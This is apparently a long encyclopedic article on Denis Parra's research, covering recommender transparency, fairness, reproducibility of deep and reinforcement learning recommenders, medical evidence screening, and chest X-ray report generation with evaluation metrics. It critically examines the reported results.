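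In the article, Parra also warns about filter bubbles, in which a system keeps showing people more of what they already like or believe. Parra connects the risk to content-based filtering. Someone who always likes news about one football team will see less and less about other teams, which is fairly harmless. With political news, the same process could reinforce a person's position and hide other views. Parra concludes that filter bubbles could damage society by strengthening people's biases, and hopes developers will aim for more inclusive access to information.

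This argument is about what could happen. The article's only reference for it is a TED talk by Eli Pariser, and the article does not measure how often recommenders narrow what people read or whether this changes their opinions. Many people choose one-sided news for themselves, so measuring the harm would require comparing what people read with a recommender to what the same people would have read without it.

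The art studies show that a more accurate recommender can offer less variety. Without explanations, people rated the neural algorithm 46.1 out of 100 for diversity, compared with 69.4 for the attractiveness algorithm. For the second experiment, Parra's group therefore sorted the 100 best candidates by visual style and took the final ten from several styles in turn. *ArtEx*, a project by Yilma, Hendrawan and colleagues including Brusilovsky, instead lets users adjust the diversity of their art recommendations. These studies are relevant to the mechanism Parra describes but not to the harm to society, because a narrow choice of paintings is very different from political bias.

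### Large models and fair treatment

Parra returned to transparency in *Aprendizaje profundo en sistemas de recomendación*, also in *Bits de Ciencia*. The article probably dates from 2021, as its newest references are from 2020. Parra asks readers to imagine that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, recommends a document and the user wants to know why. His group had already found it impossible to show the features of AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters, in a bar chart. He gives no answer, but argues that research on explanation has to advance if recommenders are to be used in critical fields such as medicine, finance or security. He has himself worked on explanation in radiology.

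Researchers have since tried to use language models to make recommendations understandable. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tested a method in which a model describes the user's tastes in plain language and then bases its recommendations on that description. On TripAdvisor data, the method scored 0.961 out of 1 on a ranking measure. A user could read the description and spot a mistake in it, but how the model turns the description into a ranking is still as hard to explain as in Parra's example.

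In another approach, a language model writes a reason for each recommendation. *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"* (2025) re-ran one such system and found that some older methods did better on certain measures of explanation quality and stability.

According to the article, recommender systems should also be fair to both users and creators. A system that suggests jobs, for instance, should give equally fair recommendations to users from different groups. Creators should get fair exposure, so a book website should be as likely to recommend women and LGBTQ writers as men.

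The second demand has more than one meaning. Suppose 300 of a website's 1,000 authors are women. If every author has the same chance of a recommendation, women get 30% of the recommendations. If women and men as groups have the same chance, women get 50%, and each woman appears more than twice as often as each man. The article doesn't specify which rule to use, or discuss what to do when readers' preferences favor one group.

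There is little public record of Parra's views on education and regulation. An undated notice from PUC Chile's Department of Computer Science, *Denis Parra comments on the potential of Artificial Intelligence in schools*, announces that the newspaper *El Mercurio* interviewed him but does not report his opinion. His curriculum vitae gives only the titles of several invited talks from 2022 on the path from user control and explainable recommendations to visual explanations of AI. His homepage, with news up to June 2026, does not mention Chile's AI bill or risks from advanced AI. The magazine articles come closest to public policy when Parra cites a US government report on AI for the challenges of transparency, privacy and robustness.

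### How much did deep learning improve recommendations?

The second article also covers a dispute about accuracy. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 deep learning recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce the results of only seven. Carefully tuned simple methods often beat six of those, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

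One of the six was a system called Collaborative Memory Networks. On data from CiteULike, the website Parra had studied as a doctoral student, it put the right article in its top five 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.1% for a basic method that looks for similar users. On data from the review site Epinions, the system scored 42.0%, while recommending the most popular items to everyone scored 54.3%. The system's original evaluation had not included that comparison.

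A longer study by the same group and Simone Boglio, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural systems.

Parra accepts that the work by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues exposed a reproducibility crisis, but he would apply their results only to traditional collaborative filtering. He argues in the article that their tests used only records of which users chose which items, while deep learning should do best with images, video, descriptions and context.

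The description is not quite exact, because one of the seven reproducible systems also used information such as film genres, and two of the simple methods could use item features. But the main point is reasonable, and the UGallery research supports it. In that research, the useful information was in the images, and neural features did better than the alternatives.

The reply does not address the problem of weak comparisons. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found that researchers were still comparing new models with poorly tuned older ones and rarely included traditional methods.

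### Why reinforcement learning helps

Parra later investigated a measured gain of this kind himself, in *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICML. The gain was puzzling because the usual test doesn't reward what reinforcement learning is designed to do, which is to maximize total reward over time. A shop's recommender might, for example, show a customer an unusual item first to learn her tastes and make better suggestions later. But researchers usually test these systems on next-item prediction, which measures only whether they can guess the next item in a recorded session. An unusual first suggestion loses points, and the recording can't show any later benefit.

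The three researchers proved that the best possible reinforcement learning policy can never beat the best possible model trained only to predict the next item on such tests, and can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor. Yet several teams had reported that adding reinforcement learning improved the scores.

Labarca and colleagues looked for the reason in SQN, a system with one neural network and two outputs. The first output predicts the next item and makes all the recommendations. The second estimates future reward and only influences what the network learns during training. A purchase is worth 5 points and a click 1, and each step counts half as much as the one before. If the customer buys two more items and leaves, the future reward is 5 + 5/2 = 7.5. Because later steps count for so little, the second output mostly has to predict the next two or three actions.

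The researchers therefore replaced it with a direct prediction of whether the next two actions would be clicks or purchases. On data from the online retailer RetailRocket, a standard network called GRU had the right item in its top five for 16.0% of purchases. Reinforcement learning raised this to 19.2%, but the replacement raised it to only 16.4%, so predicting the next two actions accounted for little of the gain.

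They then examined the reward estimates that SQN had learned. The best predictor of these was the number of items the customer had already looked at or bought in the session. When they made the second output predict only that number, the GRU network reached 19.8%, slightly better than with reinforcement learning. The count adds no new information, since the network already receives the whole session, but having to keep track of it seems to make the network retain more about the past. When the second output predicted the number of future items instead, the network reached only 3.9%.

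The substitute did better than reinforcement learning with a network called Caser (24.0% compared with 20.2%) but worse with NextItNet (30.0% compared with 33.1%). The researchers suspect that NextItNet already handles long sessions well, but they did not test this. Although Parra had called for fairness in the magazine article, they also did not check whether the gains were smaller for some groups of users, and they warn anyone deploying the method to look for such bias.

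Rajapakse and Jannach, in *Reassessing the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems for Sequential Recommendation*, reproduced the paper's main figures for reinforcement learning but found that its baseline was weak. With careful tuning and a different implementation, an ordinary GRU model without reinforcement learning did substantially better than the enhanced versions. In one test on RetailRocket purchases, it had the right item in its top five 78.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the best model with reinforcement learning and 70.0% for a simple method that looks for similar sessions. On clicks from another retailer, the gap was much smaller, at 47.7% to 46.7%.

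Labarca and colleagues' explanation may still be right for the networks they studied, since reinforcement learning also improved most of the weaker models in the new tests. But better tuning could have produced much of the improvement they set out to explain. Their data consisted only of users' interactions with items, and Parra had accepted the warning about deep learning for this kind of data a few years earlier.

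## Clinical correctness in medical AI

Parra's medical research first dealt with there being too many documents for anyone to read, a problem much like the one SetFusion addressed. He later turned to software that writes text about chest X-rays, where a wrong sentence could harm a patient.

### Screening medical evidence

Doctors who practice evidence-based health care answer clinical questions by gathering the relevant studies, which means screening long lists of search results. Epistemonikos, an online database, does much of this work for them. *EpistAid* (Donoso and Parra, 2016) presented a first interface for the task. At the time, close to 500 physicians were curating the database's articles by hand.

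In *An Interactive Relevance Feedback Interface for Evidence-Based Health Care*, Donoso-Guzmán and Parra (2018) tested a later version of EpistAid. Users accept or reject articles with a swipe, as on Tinder, and the system uses these decisions to find more articles like the accepted ones.

One of its two algorithms, Rocchio, represents the query and the articles as lists of word weights. It adjusts the query's weights toward those of the accepted articles and away from those of the rejected ones. Suppose the doctor didn't type the word "children", so its weight in the query is 0, but it averages 0.8 in the accepted articles and 0.4 in the rejected ones. If the system adds 75% of the first average and subtracts 25% of the second, the new weight is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the next search favors studies of children. The other algorithm uses BM25, the search formula from Parra's CiteULike research.

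Senior medical students tried the system on a collection of about 400,000 documents. Rocchio combined with a visualization of the documents gave the best recall (the share of relevant articles that people find) and the best F1 score, which balances recall against precision (the share of chosen articles that are relevant). Recall is especially important because a missed trial can change the answer to a clinical question. The students found BM25 without the visualization more physically and mentally demanding. The study compared forms of feedback with one another, so it didn't measure how much swiping adds to an ordinary list.

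Parra's group returned to Epistemonikos to study explanations. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer to sort articles by type, such as randomized trial or systematic review. Its average F1 was 0.97, though only 0.81 for broad syntheses. Five medical experts then each used it to classify 200 articles. The interface showed the model's predicted type and its probability. In most conditions, it also highlighted words by attention weight, a measure of how much the model drew on each word.

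The experts rated the usefulness of the probability above 4 out of 5, but that of the highlighted words mostly between 1.5 and 2.6. They rated shaded backgrounds higher than bars under the words (2.58 versus 1.75 for systematic reviews), although bar length is the more precise signal according to design theory. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights reflect a model's reasoning. The ratings do not measure whether either aid made the experts more accurate, and a high probability could mislead them when the model is wrong.

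HAIVis' *MICCAI 2025 in Daejeon, Korea* (2025) reports that Parra and Messina presented this work and a study of synthetic X-rays at a workshop of the medical imaging conference MICCAI.

### From an X-ray to a report

In radiology report generation, software writes the findings of an examination from the image. The usual design, which Parra (2023) describes in the lecture slides *Medical Imaging Reports*, combines an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, typically a convolutional neural network, turns the pixels into numbers that represent what the image contains. The decoder writes the report one word at a time, choosing each word based on those numbers and the words it has already written. A radiologist would then check the draft against the image and correct it. Parra presents the technology as a way to help radiologists, not to replace them.

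A report is clinically correct if it states the right medical findings, however fluent its wording. A model's decoder can produce convincing text even when it makes little use of the image. Radiologists write phrases such as "no pneumothorax" so often that a model can learn to repeat them regardless of what the image shows.

In *Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-rays using Templates*, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with a patient whose reference report is "Heart size is mildly enlarged. Small right pneumothorax is seen." A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The table compares three possible generated reports. ROUGE-L, a common language metric, is higher when more words appear in the same order as in the reference, and clinical F1 measures agreement on the findings.

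| Generated report | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-L | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax is seen. | 6 of 8 (75%) | 0.715 | 0 |
| The cardiac silhouette is enlarged. No pneumothorax. | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0.464 | 0.5 |
| Mild cardiomegaly. Pneumothorax on right lung. | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0.289 | 1 |

The first report is wrong about both findings but shares the most words with the reference ("heart", "size", "pneumothorax", "seen" and "is" twice). The third is right about both findings but uses different words, such as "cardiomegaly" for an enlarged heart, so it ranks last on the language metric.

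### Writing with templates

Pablo Pino, Parra and the PUC medical researchers Cecilia Besa and Claudio Lagos therefore removed the decoder. Their system, CNN-TRG, uses a convolutional network to detect which of 13 abnormalities are present. For each abnormality, the group wrote two sentences, such as "No pneumothorax is seen" and "There is pneumothorax". The system selects one sentence from each pair and joins the 13 sentences into a report.

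The group tested it on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images and their English reports. BLEU, another language metric, counts the words and short phrases that the generated and real reports share. For clinical F1, a rule-based program called the CheXpert labeler listed the abnormalities in both.

| Method | BLEU | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same healthy report for every patient | 0.137 | 0.021 |
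| The report of the most similar X-ray | 0.119 | 0.320 |
| The group's own encoder and decoder | 0.103 | 0.308 |
| Published system with the best BLEU | 0.257 | 0.228 |
| Published system with the best clinical F1 | 0.205 | 0.276 |
| Templates, one sentence per abnormality | 0.080 | 0.428 |
| Templates, some sentences grouped | 0.094 | 0.428 |

The third and sixth rows make the most informative comparison because both methods use the same image network. That network scored 0.428 with templates but only 0.308 with a neural decoder, which suggests that the decoder was losing or not using information the network had extracted. Nearly all of the templates' advantage came from recall (0.531 compared with 0.297), while precision was about the same (0.381 and 0.378).

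On the smaller IU X-ray dataset, the templates also had the best clinical F1, at 0.239. The researchers raised BLEU from 0.167 to 0.273 just by replacing several short sentences with common phrases such as "The lungs are clear", without changing the clinical score. Using the same normal report for every patient gave an even higher BLEU of 0.297.

The comparison favors templates in one respect, because the CheXpert labeler was used both to label the image network's training data and to score the results, so the network was trained on the same 13 labels used in the test. The scores for most of the published systems came from their own papers, which used different evaluation methods. Pino and colleagues also note that, to their knowledge, nobody had validated the clinical metrics with expert clinicians. The paper was one of seven candidates for best paper among 70 at its MICCAI workshop, according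 to HAIVis' *New publication in MLMI at MICCAI 2021* (2021).

Templates make findings easy to verify because each sentence comes from one yes-or-no decision, and the system can add a heat map of the image areas that influenced that decision. The group had already reviewed the field with members of PUC's radiology department in *A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation* (Messina, Pino and colleagues, 2020). Pino and colleagues wrote the next year that the field still lacked studies on explainability. In his slides, Parra describes heat maps as useful but vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image designed to mislead a model.

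The weakness of templates is that they omit some findings and details. In one example from the 2021 paper, the radiologist saw a mildly enlarged heart and a raised left diaphragm. The system correctly reported the enlarged heart but not that the enlargement was mild, and it could not mention the diaphragm because no template covered it. Someone would have to write new sentences for every additional abnormality, body part and type of scan.

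Parra concluded in the slides that the group needed a real text generator. An intermediate design from 2022, *Two-stage Conditional Chest X-ray Radiology Report Generation*, first detects which topics to report for an image and then generates sentences about each one. It outperformed earlier systems on several measures of medical correctness. Loch, Messina and colleagues still used templates in a 2024 competition, described in *iHealth-Chile-3&2 at RRG24*, and placed seventh with what they called a modest score.

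### A metric for medical meaning

Once the group used a generator that wrote free text, it could no longer judge reports by 13 labels alone. In *Extracting and Encoding*, Messina, Vidal and colleagues (2024) developed a metric that compares the facts in two reports. Álvaro Soto, who supervises Messina's doctorate with Parra, was also an author.

The first step breaks each sentence into short facts. The researchers had ChatGPT do this for a selected set of sentences, then trained a smaller model to imitate it. A second model turns each fact into a vector of 128 numbers. It is trained to place paraphrases close together and contradictions far apart, so "enlarged heart" should end up near "cardiomegaly" and "pneumothorax" far from "no pneumothorax".

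The metric, CXRFEScore, matches each fact in one report with the most similar fact in the other, averages the similarities, and repeats this in the other direction. Suppose the real report states an enlarged heart and a pneumothorax, while the generated one states cardiomegaly and no pneumothorax:

| | Cardiomegaly | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.2 | −0.3 |

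The best matches for the real facts are 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55. For the generated facts they are 0.9 and 0.1, an average of 0.50. The score is the mean of the two averages, 0.525.

In the main test, a metric had to give higher scores to pairs of sentences that agree than to pairs that contradict each other. Random guessing would score 0.5. BLEU scored 0.537 and ROUGE-L 0.547, and the CheXpert labeler, which the template study used for evaluation, was not much better at 0.592. CXRFEScore scored 0.938.

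That figure probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is because, judging by the number of pairs, about a quarter of them came from a development set that the researchers had also used in training. But the same text model did well on two sets that they had kept separate, with balanced accuracies of 94.9% and 86.4%. The researchers acknowledge that radiologists should do more of the evaluation.

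### CURE

The group's latest system also has to show where each finding is in the image. *CURE* (Messina, Villa and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR, starts from MedGemma, a medical model that takes images and text but could not mark locations. The group trained it to describe named parts of the chest and draw a box around each. A radiologist can then check a sentence against a specific region, as with the templates, but the model's wording is not fixed.

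CURE uses a curriculum that chooses training examples based on the model's mistakes. At intervals, the researchers test the model on each source of data and combine the accuracy of its boxes with its CXRFEScore. If the combined scores for three sources are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the errors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the next round takes 20%, 50% and 30% of its examples from those sources. The same rule selects more examples of the body regions and types of finding that the model handles worst. Training used at most 225,000 of about 12.9 million available examples.

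Box accuracy is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. On named body regions, CURE scored 0.601, compared with 0.249 for MAIRA-2, a Microsoft system trained on more data, some of it private. CXRFEScore rose from 0.357 to 0.549. On full reports with boxes from the PadChest-GR dataset, the box scores were nearly equal (0.265 and 0.256), and MAIRA-2 wrote the better text.

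The curriculum itself seems to have contributed little. In the group's step-by-step comparison on PadChest-GR, adding it lowered the box score from 0.185 to 0.180. Training first on body regions raised the score to 0.207, and a search for better training settings raised it to 0.265.

The paper's abstract also gives an 18.6% reduction in hallucinations, meaning abnormalities that the model describes but the radiologist's report does not support. In the detailed results, the rate across six body regions fell by 17.7 percentage points, from 26.50% to 8.78%. Most of the drop came from the collarbones, where MAIRA-2 hallucinated in about 60% of cases and CURE in 1%. Messina and colleagues attribute MAIRA-2's errors to training examples that mostly linked image regions to abnormal findings.

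For the heart, CURE's rate was much worse, at 25.67% compared with 2.00% for MAIRA-2. Without the two collarbones, CURE's average across the other four regions is 12.7%, higher than MAIRA-2's 9.3%. CURE still contradicted the radiologists' reports less often in those four regions (22.6% compared with 39.1%). The judge was another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, not a radiologist.

When writing whole reports for MIMIC-CXR, the most thorough version of CURE found 78% of the abnormalities in the radiologists' reports, but only 44% of the abnormalities it stated were in those reports. For the version of MAIRA-2 with boxes, the figures were 40% and 64%. A radiologist using CURE would have fewer omissions to catch than one using MAIRA-2, but many more false alarms to delete.

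### Synthetic images and Spanish reports

Rare conditions are hard for AI models to learn because few images show them, and synthetic X-rays might fill the gap. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) asked two residents and a radiologist with 13 years of experience to judge images from both kinds of model. Shown a real and a synthetic X-ray side by side, they made a choice in 58.5% of cases and were right in only 50.4% of those, no better than guessing.

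Images that looked real did not always show the disease in their label. Among images labeled with lung opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, readers saw the opacity in 42% of the real ones, 27% of those from a diffusion model and 7% of those from a GAN, an older type of generator. Training on such images could teach a model to call healthy lungs diseased. The images were 256 pixels square, far below clinical resolution, which probably explains the poor result for real X-rays. The abstract describes the diffusion images as more realistic overall, but the detailed results show no significant difference in most categories.

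Parra's 2023 slides list PadChest as the only major dataset with reports in Spanish, and the text of those reports had been heavily processed. The later PadChest-GR is bilingual. A project led by Parra, with Besa as co-principal investigator, aims to create and release a large set of chest X-rays with Spanish reports, and to adapt models trained on English reports to Spanish. It also explores training the image encoder on related tasks, such as detecting abnormalities, and using models that link images to text.

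Fondecyt, a Chilean public research fund, pays for the project. HAIVis' *Multimodal, multitask and transfer learning for Deep radiological report generation* gives the grant number as 1231724, and the same number appears in the acknowledgments of the group's papers from 2024 to 2026. The project page still lists the dataset among the expected results, and Parra's homepage, which has news up to June 2026, does not announce its release.

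### How close is clinical use?

*Inteligencia Artificial para escribir reportes médicos*, a 2022 infographic by Parra's group at Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, states that the researchers knew of nobody using AI-written medical reports in clinical practice. The Fondecyt page still describes current methods as too inaccurate for clinical use. The group has tested its report generators on archived images, mostly with automatic scores, so its systems remain research prototypes.

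Other teams work closer to clinical practice. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) is a collaboration between Microsoft researchers and the Mayo Clinic, and *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) presents a system for interpreting chest X-rays in clinical practice. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a trial that times radiologists as they first dictate a report without AI and later edit an AI draft. This is the right comparison for a drafting tool, but two radiologists and ten cases are far too few to measure how often errors remain in the edited report.

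AI that looks for a single condition is already in routine use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an approved tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The number of scans each radiologist handled per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the tool flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the tool was reliable, or started checking it less carefully. A full AI-written report is even harder to check carefully, because the radiologist also has to notice what the text leaves out.
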